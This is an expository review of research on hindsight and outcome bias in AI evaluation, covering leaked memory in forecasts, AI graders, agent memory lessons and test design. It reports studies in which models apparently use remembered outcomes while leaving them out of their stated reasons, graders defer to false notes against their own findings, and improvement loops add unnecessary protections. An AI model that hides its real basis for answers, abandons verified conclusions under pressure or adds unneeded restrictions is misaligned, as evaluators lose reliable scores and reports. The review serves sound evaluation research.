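Zhang and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 on 350 past cases: 98 US Supreme Court rulings, 152 basketball salaries and 100 questions in which the model had to rank five shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt with an instruction to use only information from before the cut-off, and a system called TimeSPEC. TimeSPEC limits searches by date, checks every claim against dated sources and bases its final prediction only on claims that pass.

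| Task | Measure | Plain prompt | Told the cut-off | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | Leaked influence | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.201 | 0.228 |
| Salaries | Leaked influence | 24.0% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| | Relative error (lower is better) | 0.256 | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| Share rankings | Leaked influence | 17.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.167 |

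The share rankings are the most revealing result, because nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen how a pandemic would reorder the market. A correlation above 0.5 is therefore very hard to explain without memory. Telling the model the cut-off removed four-fifths of the measured leakage but hardly changed its accuracy. Most likely, the model kept using what it remembered but left it out of its written reasons. Zhang and colleagues' measure can't detect this because it covers only the claims in those reasons. The Rotterdam supervisors' written feedback similarly didn't reveal their outcome bias.

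TimeSPEC's much lower correlation is probably closer to what a forecaster who didn't know the outcomes could have achieved. Some of the drop may also come from discarding sound background knowledge that it couldn't trace to a dated source, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of removing leaked information. For the court rulings, where measured leakage was close to zero throughout, the accuracy figures are some evidence that the model wasn't relying on remembered outcomes. A model that remembered most of the rulings and used them would have a Brier score near 0, and 0.2 is only modestly better than guessing.

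Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, avoid relying on the model's reasons. They ask what the model remembers, then check whether its forecasts are suspiciously good in the cases it remembers best. The recall question gives only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as the third option. The model's *lookahead propensity*, or LAP, is the total probability it puts on the two definite answers:

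LAP = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. When Gao and colleagues gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name and the date 29 July 2020, it assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a test showed the model the loan announcement and it predicted a rise, the grader might well be crediting the model's memory rather than its forecasting skill.

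LAP seems to track what the model saw in training. Average LAP for the share-price questions reached about 0.88 in 2020, a year of very heavy market coverage. The model's training data end in December 2023, and across 7,806 questions about 2024, LAP never exceeded 0.0001.

To find out whether memory affects forecasts, Gao and colleagues treat a forecast as

forecast = honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

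where the surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, L is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and γ is how far that memory gets into its forecasts. They can't observe γ directly, so they use LAP in place of L and fit

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error.

If γ is zero, memory does not affect the forecasts and β₃ should be zero. If memory does affect them, forecasts should predict outcomes better where LAP is high, which makes β₃ positive.

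The interaction coefficient β₃ was positive for 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023. A forecast one step better, such as "good" instead of "neutral", was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day, and a rise of one standard deviation in LAP increased that effect by about a third. For forecasts of company investment based on earnings calls, the increase was about 12%. In both cases, the interaction was no longer significant in the period after the training data ended.

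This is decent but not conclusive evidence that memory influenced the forecasts. The days a model remembers best tend to be days of dramatic news, when the headline might also be more predictive without any memory of the outcome. The check on later data is weaker than it looks, because LAP was nearly zero for every company in 2024, leaving almost no variation for the regression. The test also detects memory across a whole set of cases and can't show whether memory determined the forecast in any particular case.

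A designer could easily adapt the recall question to incidents by giving the model only the name and date of an outage and asking how it ended. The heavy recall of 2020 suggests that the model would be most likely to recall the outcomes of the best-documented incidents, which designers are also most likely to use because they have the fullest investigation reports.

### What a remembered ending does to the score

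Suppose a model remembers a share m of the endings in a test and always picks the winning answer in those cases. If its judgment alone would get a share s of the others right, its expected score is

score = m + (1 − m) × s.

If a test has 50 outages and 50 quiet cases that look alike at the decision point, a model that has memorized none of the endings would average at most 50%. A model that has memorized 30 of them would average 65%, since it would get those 30 right and about half of the other 70 by guessing. That score would look like a real ability to tell outages from quiet cases.

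Memory can also cause models to be ranked in the wrong order. A model with good judgment (s = 70%) and no memory of the cases would score 70%, while a model with worse judgment (s = 60%) that remembered 40% of the endings would score 76%. Zhu and colleagues found that leaky case text barely changed the ranking of their agents, but those agents all read the same text, whereas models differ in what they remember. When Liu and colleagues asked directly for past share prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled 88% of them, GPT-4o 79% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 53%. A newer model may also have been trained on incidents that happened after an older model's training data ended, so some of its apparent progress on a fixed set of cases could come from memory.

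These calculations assume that the answer key is based on the outcome. If the key is based only on what was known at the time, recalling the outcome can lower a model's score. For example, an alert may have carried enough risk to justify a rollback even though nothing went wrong. A model that recalls that nothing went wrong may choose to wait, which would rightly be marked as a mistake.

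## Do AI graders judge decisions by their outcomes?

Tests with thousands of runs usually rely on an AI grader, a language model that scores another system's answers or actions. If the grader can see how a run ended, the outcome could affect its scores, as it did for the Rotterdam supervisors. In experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, outcomes had large effects. An experiment on current models found little or no hindsight bias, but its questions were about everyday events, not the quality of anyone's decisions.

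### Legal judgments with two endings

Suppose John and Paul drive home equally drunk. John hits a pedestrian, but Paul gets home safely. People tend to judge John more harshly, partly because knowing about the crash makes them think an accident was more likely. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, where they repeat two human experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The cases come from Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*.

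In the first experiment, each model read a case without its ending and estimated how likely harm was. It then read either a bad or a neutral ending, with its earlier estimates still in view, and answered six questions. Two were about how likely harm really was and how likely it should have seemed to the person in the case. The others covered recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

The ending changed people's answers to every question except the one about recklessness, and the largest effect was d = 0.83. It changed GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2's answers to all six questions, with effects from d = 1.43 to d = 5.97. For Gemini Pro, it changed only the probability estimates, but the model gave just 28 usable answers out of 100.

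These figures exaggerate the difference between models and people, because d is measured in standard deviations and the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's (an average standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 1.62). At the models' average standard deviation, the largest human effect would be about 1.5 with the same gap in ratings. The smaller spread could explain the smallest effects in the models, but probably not those above 5. A hundred answers from one model are also more like a hundred answers from one person than one answer from each of a hundred people.

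In the second experiment, each model saw both endings before answering. In people, this made all the effects much smaller, and only those on blame and punishment were still more than small. GPT-4 followed the same pattern more strictly. It put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 usable runs, and its ratings of recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly, but it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. For Llama 2, most of the effects grew. Claude 2.1 gave a mixed result:

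| Claude 2.1's rating | Effect of a bad ending when it saw one ending (d) | Effect when it saw both (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm from the person's viewpoint | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

The results in the blame and punishment rows aren't clearly mistakes, since some philosophers think people deserve more blame when they cause more harm. The negligence results are harder to defend, because John and Paul took the same risk with the same information and so were equally careless. Claude 2.1 gave such people different negligence ratings even when it saw both outcomes.

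All four models date from 2023. Their results show that a language model can have a strong outcome effect, but they are a poor guide to its size in the models that grade tests today.

### A hindsight score for 20 models

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote two nearly identical templates that differed in the detail meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o filled in the templates using 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to go ahead with a drug trial. This produced 1,000 pairs for each bias. Each model answered the two versions separately by picking a point on a scale.

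In most of their tests, the score for a pair is

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers and k is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. If the answer is 40% in one version and 60% in the other, the size of the score is 20/60, or 0.33. For tests with a reference value, the general formula replaces each answer with its distance from that value. A score of 0 means that the trigger made no difference, and 1 is the maximum.

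The average score for hindsight bias was 0.33. All 20 models scored above zero, from 0.12 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while a program that answered at random scored 0.01. The lowest score is weak evidence of good judgment, because Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose an option in about a third of the tests across all biases. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much more capable model, also scored only 0.17.

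The score measures proportional change, which makes it hard to compare with the human results. A move from 20% to 30% counts the same as a move from 60% to 90%, so an average score of 0.33 can't be converted into percentage points and compared with Fischhoff's 10.8. These models, like those from 2023, have long been replaced.

### What newer models do

The evidence from 2026 is thinner. In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how exposure to future data affects language models' judgments. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the models in that study made "hindsight-sensitive shifts" when they saw complete clinical timelines. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) likewise describes outcome-dependent shifts consistent with hindsight bias. Zhu and colleagues cite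 the Matsuura study as work on hindsight in the tested model rather than in how people build a benchmark. None of these summaries gives the size of the shifts.

Jhang also ran a preregistered hindsight experiment on current models, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In a situation of this kind, somebody might leave a bicycle unlocked outside a shop, and later find it gone or find it still there. The model first estimated the probability of each outcome from the situation alone. In separate conversations, it learned that one of the outcomes had happened, and Jhang told it to set this aside and estimate the probability from the situation. The hindsight shift is the average change over the two outcomes:

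b = ½ × [(H₁ − F₁) + (H₂ − F₂)]

where F is the estimate made in foresight and H the one made after learning the outcome. If a model's estimates went from 70% to 68% for one outcome and from 20% to 19% for the other, b would be −1.5 points.

Jhang expected a positive shift, but the shift was slightly negative in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both tested settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The upper limits on the shift ranged from −0.29 points for Gemini's low-effort setting to −2.42 for its high-effort setting. When Fischhoff gave students nearly the same instruction, the reported ending still gained 9.2 points.

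The instruction to ignore the outcome seems to matter for some models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.93 points higher and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort were 0.85 points higher. Sonnet's estimates were at least 1.8 points below foresight with the instruction, so they were probably no more than about 2 points above it without the instruction. Jhang doesn't identify a cause for the negative shifts. The models may have overcorrected in response to the instruction, or they may have seen these public questions in training.

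This is good news about current models, but only for hindsight bias. The models didn't rate any decisions in the experiment, so it couldn't detect the direct effect of outcomes on grades that Baron and Hershey found with a roulette wheel. The descriptions of the situations were also far shorter than an agent's transcript.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test of outcome bias in an AI grader would be to give it two copies of an agent's transcript that differ only in the outcome, then compare the grades. No published study seems to have done this.

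The closest study on this question is *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), which compares the scores AI graders give with and without access to the outcome. The agents being graded wrote regression tests, which check that a change to a program hasn't broken something that used to work. For both graders compared this way, access to the outcome changed the scores more than evidence about how the agent had worked, which hardly changed them.

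Outcome bias would produce that pattern, but sensible updating could too, because a grader that can't fully check a piece of code learns something about its quality from hearing that it worked. Giving the grader everything the agent knew and changing only the outcome would separate the two explanations much better.

Another result from the same study suggests why some graders might rely on the outcome. The researchers tested whether scores given without the outcome helped predict a further consequence that the grader never saw, after controlling for the outcome and the cost of the run. Scores from a grader with 32 billion parameters helped, but scores from four smaller graders (4 to 14 billion parameters) reading the same transcripts made no detectable difference. A grader that can't tell good work from bad has little besides the result on which to base its score. Today's leading models are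 far larger and probably judge the work better, but that doesn't tell us whether they also give the result less weight.

Nobody knows how many marks the models developers would now use as graders deduct from a sound decision when it ends badly, or whether they pass an unsound one that succeeds by luck, as seemed to happen with some of the Dutch doctors. Longer reasoning might help a grader judge the decision separately from its result, or it might make the bias worse, as it may in people.

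### Right answers with broken reasoning

One test addresses the question indirectly by measuring fallacy oversight, in which a grader ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. The test comes from a collection of bias tests in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated it with newer graders in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*.

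The grader compares two answers to a maths or science question. Both reach the correct result, but one has a better explanation. The researchers then break the reasoning in the better answer without changing its result. The new reasoning might be that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. A grader that preferred this answer before should switch to the other one.

Lukassen and colleagues used 500 such questions. Their score is

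E = RR + CR − 1

where RR is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the reasoning is broken, and CR is the share that stay the same when the grader simply gets the original question twice. If a grader repeats its verdicts 98% of the time and sticks with the broken answer in 30% of cases, E is 0.30 + 0.98 − 1, or 28%. They call a grader biased if they can be reasonably confident that E is above 5%.

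They ran this test and eleven others on five language models from 2026 (including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5), two older language models, and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. All eight were biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and overall they were more biased than the 2026 language models. That is a reason to be careful about replacing a language model with a cheaper typed decision model, though an overall comparison can't show how any one grader handles broken reasoning.

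A bad score for fallacy oversight would not establish outcome bias, because the test changes the reasoning while both answers' final results stay correct. An outcome-swapped pair (two copies of one case that differ only in the ending) would instead keep the reasoning fixed and change the result. A grader might also keep preferring the flawed answer because it is still the more readable of the two, and the grading instructions list several criteria besides accuracy.

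If knowing the outcome biases AI graders, it probably does so most in borderline cases. The biases tested in *Justice or Prejudice?* were stronger on a set of questions where the two answers tended to be close in quality. Lukassen and colleagues similarly found that most of their tests mainly flipped verdicts that the typed decision models had been unsure about. Because obvious decisions make dull questions, the designer of an incident-based test is likely to pick borderline cases.

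### A false verdict before grading

Some AI graders can check the evidence themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four graders the agent's full transcript and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. Brown and colleagues then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found some requirements unmet. The grader confirmed the 200 rows again, but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

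They repeated this on five sets of tasks, each time with a note that contradicted the grader's original verdict. Automatic checks determined the right answers. The false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that graders had got right without it. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

The two Claude graders in the experiment rarely failed for lack of evidence. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, they investigated, stated the correct conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the note. A person who reads the grader's explanation could catch this kind of mistake, unlike the outcome bias of the Rotterdam supervisors. The Claude graders also flipped slightly more often when they investigated for longer, but the longer investigation may not be the cause, because hard cases take longer to check and may be easier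 to flip.

The wording and direction of the note made a difference:

- A note asserting that an error was present had a much larger effect than one asking the grader to check for it.
- A note naming an expert had a larger effect than one naming an earlier AI grader.
- On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success.

This experiment measures deference to an authority, so the 40% is not an estimate of outcome bias. The graders saw a false review and ended up wrong about a plain fact, whereas a grader told that an outage followed a decision would be right to believe it.

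It is still a warning for anyone who builds tests from incidents. Investigation reports contain many authoritative statements that somebody made a mistake, and a designer who pastes one into the grader's instructions is including the kind of assertion that moved these graders most. Brown and colleagues found that the note had roughly half as much effect in the middle of the transcript as in the instructions or at the end. A verdict in the middle of a long log might therefore do less harm than one in the introduction to the case, but it would probably still do some.

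### Checking success and judging a choice

Using the outcome is a mistake only for some grading tasks. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI graders, tells the grader to decide whether the agent completed its instructions and to answer true or false. The grader should base that answer on the result, for example by counting rows to check that all 200 reached the new database. An agent that correctly guesses which file to delete has still completed its task, so a grader would be wrong to fail it for guessing.

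A prompt can easily blur whether a decision was reasonable with whether it turned out well. *AgentEvolver* (2025) describes a training system in which a language model receives the task, the agent's numbered steps and the final performance score, and must attribute that score to the individual steps. The designers nonetheless treat the result as a measure of each step's logical correctness, independent of whether the run succeeded.

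The signal is unlikely to be fully independent when the grader sees the final score. Contribution also differs from correctness in ordinary cases. Suppose an agent backs up a database before changing it, and the change goes smoothly. The backup was the right decision, even though it contributed nothing to the result. If the agent had skipped the backup and the change had still gone smoothly, the final score would have been just as high.

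The graders in *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of AI evaluations of agents' work, see only the information and tools the agent had at a given step and what the agent then did. They see nothing from later in the run and no grades for earlier steps. They look for errors that could make the task fail. They may still overestimate how likely a failure was, but they can't mark a step down because of a failure that came afterwards.

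## What happens when agents learn from verdicts based on outcomes?

An unfair grade can do much more harm if an agent learns from it than if it only lowers a score, because one unlucky result may then change many later decisions. Some agents write lessons from past runs into a memory and read them before later tasks. Developers can also use scores to train the model itself. Researchers have measured how chance outcomes affect written lessons, but the danger of training on scores from past incidents is still an inference.

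### How an agent writes a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical memory system. After each task, a language model reads the record of the run and labels it a success or a failure. The model must then explain why the run worked or, if it labeled the run a failure, what went wrong and how to prevent that in future. It writes up to three short lessons, which the system adds to the agent's instructions when a similar task comes up.

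Earlier systems often learned only from successes. On a set of online shopping tasks, ReasoningBank succeeded 46.5% of the time when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures, so agents can learn something from failures. But the instruction for drawing lessons from failures assumes that the agent could have done something differently. More accurate labels of success and failure wouldn't solve this, because a sound decision can still fail.

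### A sound choice that failed by chance

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons lead agents to make bad decisions after bad luck. The study used 256 invented situations, each with a routine task and two tools that differed only in reliability. In an example that Nakayashiki gives to show the format, but didn't use in the study, an agent has to export sales records. One tool has worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145. In all 256 situations, the gap was wide enough that one more result couldn't change which tool was better.

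Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent picked either the better or the worse tool, and assigned the run a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full log, the previous result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance and collected 90,084 answers from eleven models.

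| Previous run | Chose the worse tool after reading the lesson | Chose the worse tool after reading an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The lesson added no new evidence, since the model already had the log and information about the failure. A lesson written from a success of the better tool left the rate of choosing the worse tool at 0.4% after the same failure. The failure lesson also had little effect when the previous run had succeeded, with models choosing the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. No model was given a restatement of the failure without advice, so part of the effect could come from repeating the information about the failure.

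Some lessons were reasonable advice that the model later misapplied. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. It read this lesson before the next run, then started with the worse tool because the better one had "just failed". Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

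Most of the lesson's effect came from situations in which switching was not clearly a mistake. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points with that statement and 18.1 without it. Without the statement, the better tool might still have been broken, and in the sales example switching would make sense if the chance of that were above about 28%. But the same was true for models that read the irrelevant note, and they almost never switched.

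Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect (0.2 points). The failure instruction may prompt the agent to change its plan, while after a lucky success the log still shows that the other tool is better. The scripts also differed in that the agent cited reliability when it picked the better tool but gave no reason when it picked the worse one.

### Two changes to the instruction

Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome, not to treat a single outcome as evidence about the decision, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same neutral instruction after both successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

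| Model | Irrelevant note | Standard lesson | Lesson with the added sentences | Lesson from the neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
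| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Both remedies helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The neutral instruction changed two things at once, so the study can't show which change made the difference. The differences between models are larger than the average effect of either remedy, so a developer should test the model that will write and read the lessons.

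These remedies might also stop agents from learning from failures that do carry information. Every failure in the study was temporary. If a tool has really broken, the agent should switch, and an instruction to discount single outcomes could delay the switch. A fair test of the remedies would include both temporary and lasting failures and count how often an agent sticks with a broken tool.

The study covers only one lesson, read once, before a choice that nobody carried out. In practice, agents accumulate lessons. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank and another memory system three times each on sets of web tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more from run to run with memory than without it. Three runs give only a rough measure of variation, but memory that depends on earlier results would probably compound the effects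 of early luck.

The order of the tasks also mattered. ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points when tasks came in their usual order, which starts with easy ones, but lowered it by 4.5 points when Ye and colleagues shuffled them. Some lessons recommended methods that the agents couldn't use, and clearer information about the tasks and environment recovered about a third of the loss, so luck isn't the only explanation.

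A memory system can also check a run before storing lessons from it. *MemGuard* (2026) reports that such checks kept 38 of the 60 runs that its verifier had wrongly accepted as successes out of memory. This reduces the harm from wrong verdicts, but the figure doesn't show what happens to a sound decision that actually failed.

### Fixing failures that never happened

A model told to look for a failure can propose a fix even when nothing went wrong. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a language model improves the software around an agent, such as its prompts and filters. The researchers gave five models records of a simple board game and a menu of protections they could switch on. One protection blocked a kind of illegal move that could occur only if the researchers inserted it.

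When they did insert it, the models switched the protection on in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and nothing stood out, the models never switched it on. But when a few of the legal games happened to repeat a square, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs, often explaining that repeated moves probably broke a rule. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15.

The count fell to zero when any one of three things was removed: a pattern that resembled a familiar board-game rule, a list of rules that might be incomplete, or an instruction that described the games as failures. ReasoningBank's failure instruction similarly presupposes that there is something to fix.

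The unnecessary protection blocked nothing in this game, so it did no direct harm, but this also made it hard to get rid of. Wang and colleagues built a loop that could add protections but not remove them, and accepted any change that didn't make the score worse. Even with a neutral instruction, 11 of 60 runs had acquired the unnecessary protection after four rounds. Even if the loop had allowed removals, removing this protection would not have improved the score.

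They prevented this by accepting a protection only if the model cited a confirmed failure that the protection would have stopped. The unnecessary protection was then never added, while the useful ones were still added in all 60 runs. The same rule probably wouldn't have prevented the bad lessons in Nakayashiki's study, because the better tool really had failed. An agent that learns from incidents needs to check both that the failure happened and that the decision was unsound.

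### When the stored outcome is itself a decision

Some systems show a model similar past cases instead of written lessons. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments. In the paper, a case's "recorded outcome" is the earlier decision to approve or deny the request, not what happened afterwards. So the results show how far a stored verdict can influence the next one, but they don't measure outcome bias.

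The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and placed three near-copies beside each as earlier cases. The requests fell under policies paraphrased from those of nine real companies and agencies. Changing the decisions recorded for the near-copies from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7 points. When the earlier cases instead resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek fell to 9 points, with an interval that reached zero.

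The facts of the earlier cases had the opposite effect. When those cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often if the cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. A request to refund a game after three hours of play may look weaker next to three requests that met a two-hour limit.

If a company revised old approvals to "should have denied" after learning that those customers were dishonest, an agent that learned from its records could apply that hindsight to new customers. Nobody has tested this directly, but Yao and colleagues tested a possible safeguard, in which a model decides each old case again from its facts before the agent sees it. In one analysis, wrong labels moved decisions by 18 to 40 points when the agent saw them directly, and by at most about 10 points after this check. The check fell short of its goal on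 their planned measure because the model that re-decided the cases also made mistakes.

### When would incident scores distort training?

Training makes a model more likely to repeat choices that score well. Errors in scores from past incidents could distort a model's choices only if they consistently favour some kind of behaviour, and if developers train on the scores or use them to choose between models. Other training would also have to be too weak to correct the distortion.

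*Checking the Checkers*, a review of errors in automatic grading, explains why consistency matters. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error but not a random one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the effect of random errors with the formula

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that it rejects. J is how much more often a right answer earns the reward than a wrong one. With the earlier failure rates of 20% for sound decisions and 50% for unsound ones, a grader that simply rewards success has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Training receives a weaker signal, but the signal still favours sound decisions.

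A test made only of disasters, however, can teach the wrong policy. In the earlier example of software alerts, waiting was the sound policy, but a test containing only the outages always marked it wrong and marked rolling back right. Both error rates are then 100% and J is −1, so training would teach the agent to roll back, and more runs on the same outages would reinforce that.

An agent can learn the wrong policy even from a representative set of cases if the training method ignores how much harm each mistake does. When each outage meant 200 lost minutes instead of 30, rolling back was the better policy for the same alerts. Waiting still saves 4 minutes in 95% of cases, but it loses 196 in the other 5%. GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in their scores by the spread of those scores. If one answer is to wait and the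 other is to roll back, the 4-minute gain counts as much as the 196-minute loss. The model would therefore learn to wait, because waiting does better in most cases.

Forecasting experiments have found a similar problem. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions from a betting market and rewarded each forecast by how close it came to what happened. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division by spread. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also found that GRPO made models overconfident about chance events, while two other training methods didn't.

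Learning from single outcomes worked well once Turtel and colleagues had dealt with this. With a different method and about 110,000 questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model. They showed the model each question only once, because on later passes it learned the answers instead of how to forecast. Developers have far fewer well-documented incidents than forecasting questions, so they may be tempted to train on the same incidents repeatedly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) also warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that merely justifies that outcome.

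### Averaging the right things

Averaging protects against luck only if it includes failures as well as successes. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If a system copies the actions from every past run that earned 1, a third of those actions are lucky gambles, so it gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. Paster and colleagues solved this by grouping runs with similar behaviour and labelling each run with its group's average result. In their experiment, the average payoff rose from −0.02 to 1, the best possible.

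Agents can use a similar idea when they save lessons to memory. Ouyang and colleagues had a model compare several attempts at the same task before writing lessons. The best of five attempts at each shopping task succeeded 55.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% when the model wrote lessons from each attempt separately. They didn't test the method on failures caused by chance, but when the attempts show the same choice both succeeding and failing, there is less reason to blame the choice.

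Repeating a historical incident doesn't provide this protection if the replay always ends the same way. Fifty runs then show how consistently the agent chooses, but they contain only one outcome. The designer would need many comparable cases, or a simulation in which chance events can vary between runs.

An agent could also store counts alongside its advice. In the sales example, one more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% (202 of 240 runs) to 83.8% (202 of 241).

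## How can a test grade the decision and not the result?

A designer can guard against hindsight at each stage of an incident-based test, from the case file to the final grade. Doctors and courts have used some of these safeguards for decades, but the evidence on AI graders is mostly from 2026. The combined effect of the safeguards on a replayed incident is still unknown.

### A file that stops at the decision

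The designer first sets an information cut-off and builds the case from records that already existed at that moment. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, show how a program can enforce the cut-off. Their benchmark asks AI agents to forecast the answers to 345 questions that events have since settled, using a fixed collection of 14,141 news articles. Each question comes with a simulated date, and a filter lets the agent see only

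visible evidence = {a : τ(a) < t}

where τ(a) is the date of article a and t is the simulated date. Because the collection never changes, another team can repeat the test later with the same evidence.

The filter can't remove what a model learned in training, so Chi and colleagues also leave out any question that opened before the model's training data ended. Without search, GPT-5.4 scored 69.2% before they removed those questions and 52.7% afterwards. Memory probably explains much of the drop, though the remaining questions may also have been harder. The same rule would exclude most well-known incidents from tests of a recent model.

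Six models averaged 58.7% accuracy without search and 68.8% with the dated search. Agents with live web access reached 88.8%, but live pages can contain the answer.

Chi and colleagues also use hindsight, but the agent doesn't have access to it. Once the answer is known, another AI system reads the later coverage and builds a graph of the events that led to it. The benchmark gives separate scores for the forecast, the share of the agent's sources that also appear in the later evidence, and the number of the five most important events that the agent's own graph includes.

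Keeping the scores separate is sensible, but the last two still reward hindsight. An agent loses marks for reading a source that was worth reading at the time but turned out not to matter, and some of the important events may have happened after the simulated date. With dated search, agents recovered only 9.8% of these events on average. Chi and colleagues accept that the graphs don't capture causes perfectly. In an incident-based test, a reconstruction like this would be safer for checking facts than for grading decisions.

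A date filter is not enough for records written by people. *From Sentiment to Signal*, an article on AI in intensive care, recommends checking that staff wrote every note before the prediction time, then searching the notes for signs of decisions already taken, such as a move to comfort care. It also recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay, and again without the last 48. But in patients who die, those hours may contain the most important warning signs. Likewise, cutting the last ten minutes before an outage might remove whatever made the decision difficult.

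Hindsight can also affect which facts a test includes, even if they all have correct timestamps. Ling found that a model did far better with evidence picked in hindsight, even though all of it came from the original case. The designer can avoid this by supplying the whole record or by asking someone who doesn't know the outcome to shorten it. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a plan for reviewing studies of a chest-pain score, describes the same risk in medical research. Someone coding old records may rate a patient's history "highly suspicious" because they know the patient later had a serious cardiac event. The score would then seem to predict such events better than it does.

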